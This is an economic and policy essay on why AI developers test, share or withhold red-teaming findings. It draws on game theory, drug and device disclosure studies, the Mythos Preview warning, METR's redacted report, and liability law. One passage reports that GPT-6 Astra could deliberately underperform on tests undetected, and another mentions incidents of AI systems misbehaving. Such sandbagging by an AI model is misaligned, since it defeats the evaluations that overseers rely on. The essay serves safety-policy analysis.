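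Nobody has measured the share that a tester loses, and the example's figure of one fifth could be much too high. The example also assumes that every additional rival adds to the tester's loss. If the number of customers is limited, the loss may not grow much as more developers enter, because a customer who leaves for one rival can't also leave for another.

If a developer can keep its findings secret, neither fear of bad publicity nor fear of helping rivals has to reduce its testing. Kao (2022) found that drug companies in more competitive markets are less likely to disclose the results of their clinical trials. In the example, a developer that kept its findings secret would go back to 10 units of testing effort, and its effort would fall to 2 only if the findings got out anyway.

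Developers can be better off with less testing if they share what they find. If all five keep their findings secret, they put in 50 units of testing altogether, each worth 10 to one developer, for a total benefit of 500. If they must publish and therefore cut back to 2 units each, they put in only 10 units, but each is worth 10 to all five developers, so the total benefit is still 500. The testing costs them 10 altogether instead of 250. This assumes that every finding is as useful to rivals as to the tester. Requiring developers to publish attacks that work on only one model would discourage testing without helping anyone else.

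Competition can also lead firms to spend more on safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an article on insuring AI developers, reviews economic models of product safety. When customers can easily switch between similar products, firms may compete so hard on safety that they spend more on it than is worthwhile for society. Spillovers weaken this motive because a firm gains few customers from an improvement that its rivals can copy. The article also notes that competition makes it harder to recover fixed costs. For example, a $3 million test that saves a developer $1 per customer pays off with five million customers but not with two million.

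### Waiting for someone else to test

In the five-developer example, one developer's findings never make another's redundant, which is unrealistic for some tests. If one developer shows that a certain kind of misbehaviour can occur, the others don't need to show it again, so each would prefer that somebody else paid for the work.

Diekmann (1985) analysed this kind of situation in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. Suppose each of n developers gains B if at least one of them runs a test, and each developer that runs it pays C, which is less than B. They decide at the same time, without talking to one another. A developer should then test only if it expects none of the others to.

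If all the developers behave alike, each must test with a probability that leaves the others indifferent between testing and waiting. Let q be the probability that a developer waits. Testing earns it B − C for certain. Waiting earns it B unless the other n − 1 developers all wait too, which happens with probability qⁿ⁻¹. The two options are equally good when qⁿ⁻¹ = C/B, so the probability that nobody tests is

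qⁿ = (C/B)^(n/(n−1)).

If the test costs a quarter of what it is worth to each developer, the results are as follows.

| Number of developers | Chance that a given developer tests | Chance that nobody tests | Chance that two or more test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 75% | 6% | 56% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% | 46% |
| 20 | 7% | 23% | 42% |

As the number of developers grows, each becomes so much less likely to test that the chance of nobody testing rises. Money is also wasted, since with five developers, at least two pay for the same test nearly half the time. On average each earns 0.75B, no more than it could have guaranteed itself by always testing. If the five had split the cost of a single test, each would have earned 0.95B.

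People only partly behave as the theory predicts. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) tested the game in groups of different sizes. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted, but larger groups were also less likely to have no volunteer, which contradicts the theory. Adding some randomness to people's choices can explain this, because even a large group needs only one person to volunteer when the theory predicts waiting. The 18% in the table illustrates how waiting could go wrong and is not a forecast for five AI companies.

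Unlike Diekmann's players, AI developers can also talk to one another and read one another's system cards before deciding what to test. They have different amounts at stake, too. A developer with hundreds of millions of users may find a test worth its full cost even if everybody else benefits for free, in which case smaller developers can safely wait for it to run the test.

The results on transfer suggest that waiting would also suit some developers better than others. The developer of the most robust model learns almost nothing from attacks on weak models, so it has to find its own model's flaws. A developer with a weaker model can learn a lot from the leader's findings. But neither can rely on rivals to test a new model, because rivals have no access to it before release and their results on other models might not apply to it. Developers have most reason to wait when the work is building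 test tools or researching new kinds of danger.

Testing first can also delay a release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. This risk adds to C, on top of spending on staff and computing, and makes waiting for a rival to test first more attractive.

### Reasons to test even if rivals benefit

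One developer's accident can hurt the whole industry, so each developer has a stake in its rivals' safety. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, US nuclear operators set up an organisation to inspect one another's plants, because another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. A serious accident with one company's AI could likewise frighten other companies' customers or bring in rules that apply to every developer.

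If this stake is worth a tenth of what the rivals gain from a test in the five-developer example, a unit of testing brings the tester an extra 4. The tester would then put in 14 units if it lost no business to its rivals, and 6 if it lost business worth a fifth of their gains. In the volunteer's dilemma, a shared reputation raises B. Doubling B would cut the chance that none of the five developers tests from 18% to 7%.

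This reason to help rivals applies only if the public blames the industry as a whole for an accident. If customers can tell a careful developer from a careless one, a rival's accident may send them to the careful one, which then has less reason to help its rivals avoid accidents. A very large accident would be harder to profit from. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI when moving too far ahead of safety research could lead to disaster. Part of its argument is that a firm can pause and rely on its rival's own interest in avoiding the disaster. The model is about the speed of development, though, and a firm that can rely on its rival's caution might also leave the testing to that rival.

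A second reason to test is that a developer may need its own research to make use of other people's. The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1989 that a firm's research both produces new knowledge and helps the firm use knowledge from outside, so spillovers can lead firms to do more research. An AI developer that reads about a rival's finding still needs people who can reproduce it, judge whether the developer's own model has the same problem and fix it, and these are largely the people who do red teaming.

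Suppose that in the five-developer example, a developer that puts in e units of effort can use only a fraction e/80 of what its rivals learn. If each of the four rivals puts in 20 units, their findings would be worth 800 to a developer that could use them all. Each unit of its own effort lets it use another eightieth of them, worth 10, on top of the 10 that the unit is worth directly. The developer therefore also puts in 20 units, twice as many as when it could use its rivals' findings without effort. But it ends up worse off, earning 200 instead of 450, because it can use only a quarter of what the others learn.

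### What happened when firms had to publish bad news

The best evidence on how firms react to each other's bad results comes from medicine. In a study of medical devices, Kao and Cunningham found that innovation fell by 17%. They also separated two possible causes of the decline.

From 1999, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave makers of certain devices an exemption that let them report deaths, injuries and malfunctions in summary form. The FDA left these reports out of its public database, and few people outside the companies knew. Kao and Cunningham counted applications to sell new devices in markets with and without hidden reports, before and after the FDA released the reports in June 2019. The FDA had started to withdraw the exemption in 2017, so some firms lost the ability to hide their own reports two years before they could read their competitors'.

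Applications fell somewhat after 2017 and considerably more after 2019. Firms whose own products had caused harm cut back during the first period, and firms responded to competitors' reports after the release. Applications also fell in markets for technologically related devices, where firms had no newly released reports of their own. According to Kao and Cunningham, the decline was smaller in markets without close substitutes, and the devices firms did introduce were safer and of higher quality.

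The firms clearly paid attention to their rivals' safety records, but this is not the same as free-riding. They learned that a type of device was riskier than they had thought, and some decided not to build another. A developer that dropped a dangerous AI product after reading about a competitor's failure would be reacting the same way, and society might well be better off.

In *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*, Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2025) found something similar for drugs. A US law passed in 2007 required companies to publish detailed results of their clinical trials, including failures. The researchers followed 6,537 drug projects at 1,056 companies from 2002 to 2012. After the law, a project's chance of being suspended in a given year rose by 4.7 percentage points, allowing for differences between projects and companies, compared with an average of 11% over the whole period.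 Companies also started fewer new projects.

A simple comparison of the years before and after 2007 could pick up other changes, such as the financial crisis. So Hsu and colleagues also compared diseases studied mostly by companies with diseases studied by many university researchers. Medical journals had pushed academics towards openness since 2004, so the law revealed less new information about the second group. Suspensions rose more for the first group, but the estimated difference between a disease with no academic trials and one with only academic trials is just 2.7 percentage points or so. Companies seem to have been learning from their rivals' failures. Before the law, a company was less likely to give up when its rivals did, perhaps because it then faced less competition. Afterwards, detailed news of a rival's failure made it more likely to give up too. Serious harm to patients also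 became less frequent among the companies the law affected most.

Like the device study, this one measures innovation, not safety testing. When a company abandons a drug or device, people lose its benefits but also avoid its risks, whereas an AI developer that abandons a test may still release the model.

*Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* (Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence of firms waiting for one another's results. In 2017 the FDA extended the duty to publish trial results to drugs it had never approved. Companies then reported the results of 75% of unsuccessful mid-stage trials, up from 60%. But the typical mid-stage trial also took longer, about 900 days instead of 700. The share of early-stage trials that companies followed with another trial within a year fell from nearly 70% to less than half.

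Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that rising costs or new technology could also have slowed the trials. Their more convincing result is that, after 2017, companies were less likely to start a trial when many related trials had finished but not yet reported. There was no such effect before 2017, when companies had less reason to expect those results to appear. This is what one would expect if companies were waiting for the results.

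In *Learning from Failure*, Wang studied the same extension of the rules and found an increase in new trials, which came from trials of existing drugs, not new ones. Both findings could be right, since companies may have moved quickly to build on what was already known while holding back on drugs that nobody had tried. In AI, developers would similarly test plenty for familiar jailbreaks but search less for dangers that no developer has yet reported. An AI developer would also lose less by waiting than a drug company, which can't sell its drug until the trials are done.

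## When a safety warning tells rivals that a developer is ahead

The drug and device companies were reacting to details of their competitors' failures. An AI developer can tell its competitors something useful without publishing any details. If it warns that its new model can break into well-defended computer networks, they learn that somebody has built a model capable of that. The warning gives them nothing to copy, unlike the attacks and fixes that developers usually learn about from each other's tests. But it may convince them that they are falling behind and lead them to speed up their own research.

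Rivals can infer from a safety warning that a developer is ahead because the abilities that make a model dangerous often make it valuable too. In April 2026 Anthropic warned that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released, was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, these dangers came from general improvements, not from special training in hacking. Competitors could therefore treat the warning as evidence of Anthropic's overall progress.

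Many red-teaming findings don't reveal that a developer is ahead. If testers get a chatbot to insult its users, for example, rivals learn nothing about who is ahead. Once a developer releases a model, rivals can also measure its abilities themselves, so they no longer need a warning to learn about its lead. The problem therefore mostly affects tests for dangerous capabilities before release, which could also give defenders the most time to prepare. For those tests, the rivals' reaction adds to R, the term in the developer's calculation for the loss from helping rivals. Cutting the technical details from a report doesn't remove this added loss.

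### A developer, its rival and the defenders

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) analyses this problem mathematically. In its model, a developer that has just evaluated its AI system knows whether its research is advanced and whether the evaluation produced proof of a dangerous capability. The developer can publish a warning only if it has proof, and even then it may stay silent, so false alarms are impossible but dangerous capabilities can go unreported.

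Defenders who hear a warning take precautions, such as patching software, that make an accident less likely. A rival developer also hears it and decides whether to keep to its research schedule or speed up, perhaps by bringing forward a training run. The rival accepts that the danger is real. It can't see how advanced the developer that issued the warning is, but it knows that advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often. In Ding's numerical example, 20% of evaluations produce a dangerous finding. Of the developers with such a finding, 70% are advanced, compared with 10% of those without one.

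Speeding up is worth v_H to the rival if the developer is advanced and v_L if it is not. Ding assumes that v_H is larger, because a rival that waits could lose a market it still has a chance of winning. Speeding up costs c. Once a warning has confirmed the danger, it costs a further h, because hurrying now carries more risk of an accident that would hurt the rival too. If the rival thinks that the developer is advanced with probability m, its expected gain from speeding up after a warning is

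m·v_H + (1 − m)·v_L − c − h.

This is positive only if m is greater than

u = (c + h − v_L)/(v_H − v_L).

In the example, v_H is 10, v_L is 0, and c and h are both 3, so u is 0.6. The rival speeds up only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that the developer is advanced. When it has heard no news, it expects to lose 1.4 by speeding up, so it keeps to its schedule.

A warning thus gives the rival reasons both to slow down and to speed up. If dangerous findings were only slightly more common in advanced projects, the danger would outweigh the news of progress and the rival would never speed up. Ding also notes that the assumption about v_H fails if the developer's lead is too large for anyone to close, because news of such a lead would discourage the rival.

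### Why advanced developers warn less often

The developer's return from warning, b, includes its own benefit from the defenders' precautions and any outside reward, such as a subsidy or good publicity. Preparing the warning costs k, which covers work such as having the evidence checked and removing details attackers could use. In the example, k is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. If the rival speeds up, a less advanced developer loses 1, while an advanced one loses 3 because it has a lead to lose.

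Suppose b is 4 and the rival never reacts. Every developer with a dangerous finding warns if its cost is below 4. Both types warn equally often, so 70% of warnings come from advanced developers. That is above the 60% threshold, so the rival would do better to speed up.

Now suppose the rival always speeds up. An advanced developer's return falls to 1, and a less advanced developer's falls to 3. Far fewer advanced developers now warn, and they send only 44% of the warnings, so the rival would do better to keep to its schedule.

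The two sides can settle only in between, where exactly 60% of warnings come from advanced developers and the rival does equally well whether or not it speeds up. In the example, this happens when the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. Advanced developers then warn if their cost is below 2.18, and less advanced ones if it is below 3.39. As a result, 18% of advanced developers with a dangerous finding report it, compared with 28% of less advanced ones. At a cost of 3, a less advanced developer would warn and an advanced one would stay silent, even with identical evidence.

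Real companies are unlikely to set their research schedules at random, but Ding gets similar results when rivals differ in how much speeding up costs them, so that only some react to a warning. There is also some evidence from finance that companies make this sort of inference. Ding cites a 2025 study by Heinle and colleagues, which found that a company's short-term earnings forecasts hint at its long-term prospects and prompt rivals to invest. In that study, however, the companies with the best prospects had more reason to publish their forecasts.

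### Paying developers to warn

Since many dangerous findings go unreported, a government might offer to pay developers for reporting them. In Ding's example, the payments lead to more warnings, but the rival also speeds up after a larger share of those warnings.

Suppose b rises from 4 to 7 while the rival still speeds up after 61% of warnings. The extra money increases the number of advanced developers who send warnings by a larger proportion than it does for other developers, because fear of the rival had deterred more of them. Advanced developers would then send 65% of the warnings, so the rival would gain by speeding up more often. At b = 7 the rival speeds up after every warning, and even then 61% of warnings come from advanced developers.

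Ding assumes that the chance of an accident is 10% if the developer has a dangerous finding and 2% if it doesn't, so the average chance is 3.6%. The defenders' precautions reduce the chance by 3 percentage points, and a rival that speeds up increases it by 4 points.

| Return to warning (b) | Advanced developers that warn | Other developers that warn | Warnings after which the rival speeds up | Change in accident risk, percentage points |
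| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 (no outside reward) | 3% | 5% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 2.475 | 11% | 18% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 4 | 18% | 28% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 7 | 33% | 50% | 100% | +0.077 |

The percentages of developers that warn are calculated only among those with a dangerous finding. The changes in risk are small because they are averages over all projects, most of which have nothing to report. At b = 4, each warning removes 3 points of risk and adds 2.4 (61% of 4), so it still reduces risk by about 0.6 points. At b = 7, each warning increases risk by one point overall. Risk is lowest at b = 2.475. Above that value, the rival's additional haste adds more risk than the extra warnings remove.

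An official who judged a subsidy by the warnings it produced could miss all this, because there would be more warnings, all accurate, and the share from advanced developers would stay at 60% until b reached 6.6. If rivals' costs differ, that share rises slightly with the reward, but less than it would if the rivals didn't react.

The numbers in the example are illustrative, not estimates from data. Warnings can increase risk only if the rival's haste adds more risk than the precautions remove. If the 3 and the 4 were swapped, warnings would reduce risk however large the reward. Nobody has measured either effect for AI.

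### Telling defenders but not the rival

Ding then lets the developer report to defenders confidentially. In the example, a confidential report reaches fewer defenders, so it reduces risk by 2 points instead of 3, and it is worth 3.75 to the developer instead of 4.

An advanced developer that reports in confidence gives up 0.25 but avoids a loss of 3 whenever the rival would have sped up. It therefore prefers the confidential channel if the rival speeds up after more than 0.25/3, or about 8%, of public warnings. But if every advanced developer reported in confidence, only less advanced ones would warn in public, and the rival would have no reason to speed up. So the share of public warnings after which the rival speeds up falls from 61% to about 8%.

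About 31% of advanced developers and 33% of the others now report their dangerous findings. Only advanced developers use the confidential channel, and two-thirds of those that report still do so in public. Accident risk falls by 0.159 percentage points, more than six times the earlier reduction. Most of the improvement comes from the rival's restraint, because each public warning now reduces risk by 2.7 points instead of 0.6.

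This assumes that the rival never hears about confidential reports and that these reports earn the same outside reward as public ones, 3.25 of the total return. If that reward were good publicity, a confidential report could not earn it and would be worth only 0.5 to the developer. By Ding's formula, nobody would then use the confidential channel, and the rival would still speed up after 61% of warnings.

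### Warnings that earn no reward

Ding proves that voluntary warnings reduce accident risk if the developer gets no outside reward for giving them, even when they make the rival speed up. The proof relies on the developer's own stake in avoiding an accident. Suppose an accident would cost the developer 25. Precautions that reduce the risk by 3 percentage points are then worth 0.75 to it, and a rival whose haste adds 4 points costs it 1. The developer also bears the expense of preparing the warning and may lose business to the rival. It will therefore warn only if it expects the precautions to reduce the risk by more than the rival's haste increases it.

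The proof compares only warning with silence. In the example, a moderate reward reduces risk further, because an unrewarded developer warns too rarely, ignoring the harm an accident would do to everyone else. If b is no more than 1 and every developer expects the rival to treat any warning as a sign of a large lead, all of them may even stay silent. Ding argues that this silence is unstable, because less advanced developers have the most to gain from breaking it and the rival should realise that.

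The result also requires the developer to judge the risks correctly and to be harmed by the same accidents that the rival's haste makes more likely. If precautions mainly protected the developer's own customers while a hurried rival mainly endangered other people, the developer might warn when silence would be safer. Most public warnings also bring the developer some reward, which for Ding includes publicity and legal protection as well as money.

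### What this implies for the decision to test

Ding analyzes a developer that already has its finding, and leaves the question of how disclosure rules affect testing to other researchers. But the numbers in the example can be used to calculate how much a developer would value the finding before it tests.

When b = 4 and warnings are voluntary, a dangerous finding would be worth 0.67 on average to any developer if the rival never reacted, because the developer could collect the return whenever its reporting cost was low enough. The rival's reaction reduces that value to 0.48 for a less advanced developer and 0.20 for an advanced one. The value can't fall below zero, because the developer can still keep the finding to itself, so fear of the rival's reaction weakens one reason to test but doesn't make testing harmful to the developer.

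A duty to publish would change this. The rival would know that the developer had to publish, so a dangerous finding would mean a 70% chance that the developer was advanced. The rival would therefore speed up every time. Suppose the law pays no reward and reporting is free. An advanced developer with a dangerous finding gains 0.75 from the defenders' precautions and loses 3 to the rival, for a net loss of 2.25. A less advanced one loses 0.25.

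Advanced developers are also more likely to find something dangerous (64% against 8% for the others in the example). Before counting the value of fixes, an advanced developer therefore loses 1.4 on average from a test, and a less advanced one loses 0.02. A duty to publish would discourage testing most among the developers most likely to have built something dangerous.

Skipping the test might not hide a developer's lead for long. If rivals could see who had skipped it, and realised that advanced developers had the most reason to, they would treat the missing test as a sign of a lead. Customers reason the same way when they take a developer's silence as bad news, except that rivals would infer good progress.

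### The warning about Claude Mythos Preview

Ding's opening example is Anthropic's announcement of 7 April 2026, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic wrote that its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. The company did not release the model to the general public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, and to more than 40 other organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their software.

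Anthropic withheld the details of unpatched flaws but disclosed the model's abilities. In its announcement, it published test results and said that Mythos Preview had the highest scores of any model on a variety of coding tasks. Unlike the rivals in Ding's analysis, Anthropic's rivals didn't have to infer from the danger that it was ahead. Google, which builds competing models, was one of the partners. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested the model and found it a step up from earlier ones, according to OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

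Two weeks later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the presentation "fear-based marketing" on the *Core Memory* podcast. He compared it to building a bomb and then selling shelters to chosen customers for $100 million, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. If Altman was right, the warning brought Anthropic a large outside reward, so the proof that unrewarded warnings reduce risk doesn't apply. A developer that can attract customers by describing a danger also has an extra reason to test for it.

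The warning also cost Anthropic money. The company promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, and it gave up ordinary sales of its most capable model. But on 9 June it released a model of the same class, Fable 5, to the general public, as Nolan (2026) reported. The release fits Altman's account, because the April warning had advertised a kind of product that went on sale two months later. It fits Anthropic's account equally well, because the company had said in April that it wanted to release such models once it had built better safeguards. Altman runs a competitor, so he had reason to play the warning down.

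It is unknown whether Anthropic's warning made OpenAI speed up, and Ding concludes that public records can't show whether it changed OpenAI's release schedule. A week after the warning, OpenAI expanded a programme that gives selected security professionals access to its models, but the programme had existed since February, and helping defenders isn't the kind of haste that adds to risk in the theory. There is better evidence that OpenAI reacts to news of progress in general. It began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. But the rumoured breakthrough was in mathematics and carried no danger that might have made OpenAI hesitate.

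Evidence of danger can also slow developers down. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved. In Ding's terms, h had risen enough to outweigh the value of staying ahead. The comparison with a rival's warning is loose, because a company has more reason to be careful after watching its own systems misbehave than after only reading such a warning.

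Researchers would need to compare a rival's actions with its earlier plans to find out whether a warning caused it to hurry, and developers rarely publish their plans. Testing whether advanced developers stay silent more often would be harder, because it requires a record of the dangerous findings that nobody published. Ding suggests that an oversight body or outside evaluator could keep confidential logs of evaluations for this purpose. Even in the example, 18% of advanced developers with a dangerous finding speak up, so the Mythos warning doesn't refute the prediction.

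The case for programmes like Glasswing looks stronger when no rival developer acts on the warning. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, model a contest between defenders and attackers who both rely on the same developer's AI. If the developer releases a new model to everyone at once, defenders gain little, because patching takes longer than attacking. If defenders get it first, they can fix flaws while attackers are still using the previous generation. Mozilla, for example, used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the model's public release. The analysis includes what the developer loses by delaying a release but leaves out competing developers. A rival that responded to the warning by rushing out a similar model would shorten the defenders' head start.

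### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

Fear of helping rivals is easier to document in a more recent case. From August to October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a speedup of 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them.

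Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR had the right to tell readers when it did. According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed the cuts at "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the cuts made METR's work harder to check.

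These cuts mainly protect Anthropic against ordinary spillovers. They stop rivals from learning how Anthropic sped up, but METR still published its conclusion that Anthropic had done so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the report led many readers to expect faster progress, even though Anthropic had removed the analysis of what might slow that progress. Competitors could draw the same conclusion. They could also infer from the size of the cuts that Anthropic had something worth copying.

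Anthropic may have been more worried about technical secrets than about the signal, or it may have felt obliged to let METR publish its conclusions. Outsiders also cannot check that everything removed would have helped a competitor, and a company could give the same reason for removing something embarrassing. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues more generally that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on judgments whose evidence is hidden.

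In an earlier report in August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two and said that this was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above two was plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public version left out the possibility of a factor above two, as one would expect of a developer that feared its rivals' reaction, but a company that simply preferred to give its best estimate might have left it out too.

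None of this shows that Anthropic tested less. It gave METR internal training data, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with its researchers. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it gives evaluators this kind of access because it can't publish everything relevant to safety, including commercially sensitive facts about its computing and training. If it had been unable to remove those facts from the published report, it might have shown METR less.

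## When findings become evidence in lawsuits

Anthropic could cut confidential material from METR's report because METR had agreed to this beforehand, but people who sue a developer make no such agreement. In a US civil lawsuit, each side can demand the other's relevant documents and question its staff under oath, a process called discovery. A developer that leaves a red-teaming result out of its system card may still have to give that result to someone who claims the model hurt them.

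### What a test result can prove

How much a red-teaming finding hurts a company in court depends on what the injured person has to prove. Under negligence law, a company pays only if it took less than reasonable care. An internal report that describes a flaw before the accident shows that the company knew of the danger and, if it also suggests a repair, that the company could have done something. US juries can also award punitive damages, on top of compensation, against a company that knowingly ignored a danger.

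Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes however careful it was, so what it knew matters less. But victims must still show that the product caused the harm, and a test record can help them.

Legal privilege lets a company keep some documents and communications out of court. The best-known kind protects confidential exchanges between lawyers and clients about legal advice. Sending routine test results to a lawyer doesn't make them privileged. In 2020 a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, because the bank would have needed a similar report even if nobody had threatened to sue. Meta lost its privilege for a different reason, after a judge found that its lawyers had advised researchers to limit their work.

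Plaintiffs in US federal court generally can't use a repair made after an accident as proof that the company was at fault, because companies might otherwise put off repairs. The rule doesn't cover tests the company ran before the accident.

### Whether liability rewards ignorance

Polinsky and Shavell left this problem out of their model, in which firms test after deciding how careful to be. Shavell had addressed it earlier in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992), which asked when liability gives a company good reason to find out how dangerous its activity is. The answer depends on what courts hold against a company that didn't find out.

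Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a flaw that would cause $50 million of harm. A test costs $2 million and shows whether the flaw is there. A repair costs $12 million and cuts the harm to $10 million. Repairing the model without testing it would cost $12 million to prevent $8 million of harm on average, so a developer that doesn't test won't repair the model, and the expected harm is $10 million. With the test, the total expected cost to everyone is 2 + 0.2 × (12 + 10) = $6.4 million, so the test is worth running.

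| Liability rule | Developer's expected cost without the test ($ million) | Developer's expected cost with the test ($ million) | Does it test? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict liability | 10 | 6.4 | Yes |
| Negligence, judged on what the developer knew | 0 | 4.4 | No |
| Negligence, judged on what it should have known | 10 | 4.4 | Yes |

Strict liability works well here because the developer pays for everything, so its costs equal the total costs to everyone. If a court asks only what the developer knew, a developer that didn't test pays nothing, because leaving the model alone was reasonable given how little it knew. The victims then bear $10 million of harm on average. A developer that tests and finds the flaw has to pay for the repair or lose in court.

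The usual reply to the claim that liability rewards ignorance, shown in the last row, is that a court can find a developer negligent for skipping the test if a reasonable developer would have spent the $2 million on it. In 1973, for example, a US appeals court held in an asbestos case that a manufacturer must know what an expert in its field would know and has a duty to test its products.

A negligence rule can even lead to too much testing, a possibility that Shavell and Louis Kaplow also raised in 1992. A developer that repairs the flaw pays nothing for the $10 million of harm that remains, because it took reasonable care. If the court looked only at whether the developer had repaired the flaw, the developer would be willing to pay up to $7.6 million for a test that is worth $5.6 million to society as a whole.

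The reply is strongest for tests that other developers already run. A court can much more easily blame a developer for not trying well-known jailbreaks on its model than for missing a kind of misbehaviour that nobody had yet thought to look for. Each published finding makes it harder for other developers to plead ignorance. After OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, for example, a rival could hardly tell a court that it had no reason to check its own models. Liability therefore encourages tests that have become standard much more than original research into new dangers.

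### When the record makes a lawsuit easier to win

Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) point out in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* that in Shavell's model, investigating a risk does not make a company any more likely to get caught. Shavell's favourable result for strict liability depends on this assumption. In reality, investigating can make a company more likely to get caught, because the findings may leak or come out in court.

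Suppose that victims of the flaw have only a 60% chance of proving that the model caused their harm. Under strict liability, the untested developer now expects to pay $6 million. If the test leaves no record, a developer that runs it expects to pay 2 + 0.2 × (12 + 6) = $5.6 million, so it still tests. But if the test record lets victims prove their case every time, the developer pays for all the harm that the repair didn't prevent. Its expected cost rises back to $6.4 million, and it skips the test.

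In earlier theoretical work, Pfaff and Sanchirico proposed cutting a company's penalty to the extent that its own investigation helped to catch it. In the example, a court would reduce damages by 40% whenever the developer's records supplied the proof. The developer would then be no worse off for having kept records, so it would test. Victims would collect less per case but suffer fewer of the $50 million accidents.

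Insurance can make people and companies prefer not to know about a risk, even when the test is free. In *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014) studied people and companies that dislike risk and can buy full cover at a fair price. They found that without insurance, liability gives even these people and companies a reason to learn about the harm they might cause, but that insurance may remove this reason.

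To see why, suppose an untested developer pays a premium of $10 million. If it tests, it has an 80% chance of finding nothing, and its premium falls to zero. In the other 20% of cases, the repair and a new premium cost a total of $45 million. Testing saves $1 million on average, but it replaces a certain bill of $10 million with a one-in-five chance of a $45 million bill. A cautious developer may prefer the certain bill. Bajtelsmit and Thistle call this gamble "classification risk" and show that it can outweigh the benefit of better precautions under both strict liability and negligence.

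The effect depends on whether insurers can tell which customers have learned about their risks. In earlier research on the frequency of accidents, the same two economists found that if insurers can't tell, learning about a risk always benefits the customer, because it can then choose the policy that suits what it found. Insurers could also make testing a condition of cover, so that developers couldn't buy insurance without it. A $45 million bill is frightening for a start-up but not for the largest AI developers, so this problem should mainly affect small companies.

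### What happened when regulators forgave self-reported violations

US environmental law provides the closest test of a remedy. Companies have to look for their own violations because regulators can't check everything themselves. Occidental Petroleum, for example, had to monitor 140,000 points in Texas for possible leaks. But in several well-publicised cases, including one involving the brewer Coors in Colorado, companies discovered that practices they had thought harmless broke the rules, reported them to regulators, and received large fines.

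By August 2001, 25 states had passed laws that let companies keep environmental self-audits out of court, and 21 offered some immunity to companies that reported and corrected their own violations. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed what it called "secrecy and amnesty" laws and threatened to take regulatory powers away from states that had such laws. It had introduced a narrower policy of its own in 1995.

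An EPA fine has two parts. One takes back whatever the company gained by breaking the rules, and the other, the "gravity" part, is a punishment. Under the 1995 policy, as revised in 2000, the EPA waives all of the gravity part if a systematic audit found the violation and the company reports it within 21 days, corrects it within 60, and takes steps to prevent a repeat. If the company found the violation some other way, the EPA waives 75%. It waives nothing for repeated violations or for those that have caused or may cause serious harm.

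By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and the EPA presented this as a success. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared about 3,400 violations disclosed under the policy between 1994 and 1999 with those that the EPA had found by its usual methods. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations but only 17% of those the EPA had found. The telephone company GTE alone disclosed 511 failures to tell the authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid. Before any reduction, the average fine was $5,674 for a disclosed violation and $17,800 for one that the EPA had pursued through its own administrative process.

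The design of the discount may explain much of this. Suppose that the gravity part makes up a fraction x of the fine F, and that the company puts the chance of getting caught at p. If it reports the violation, it pays F(1 − x). If it stays silent, it expects to pay pF. It should therefore report only if

x > 1 − p.

GTE saved $52,264 by not reporting its batteries, and the gravity part came to $2.38 million, or 98% of the total. Reporting made sense if GTE thought it had more than about a 2% chance of getting caught. For a company that had saved a lot of money by releasing pollution, the gravity part might be only half of the fine, and reporting would make sense only if the company thought it had more than a 50% chance of getting caught.

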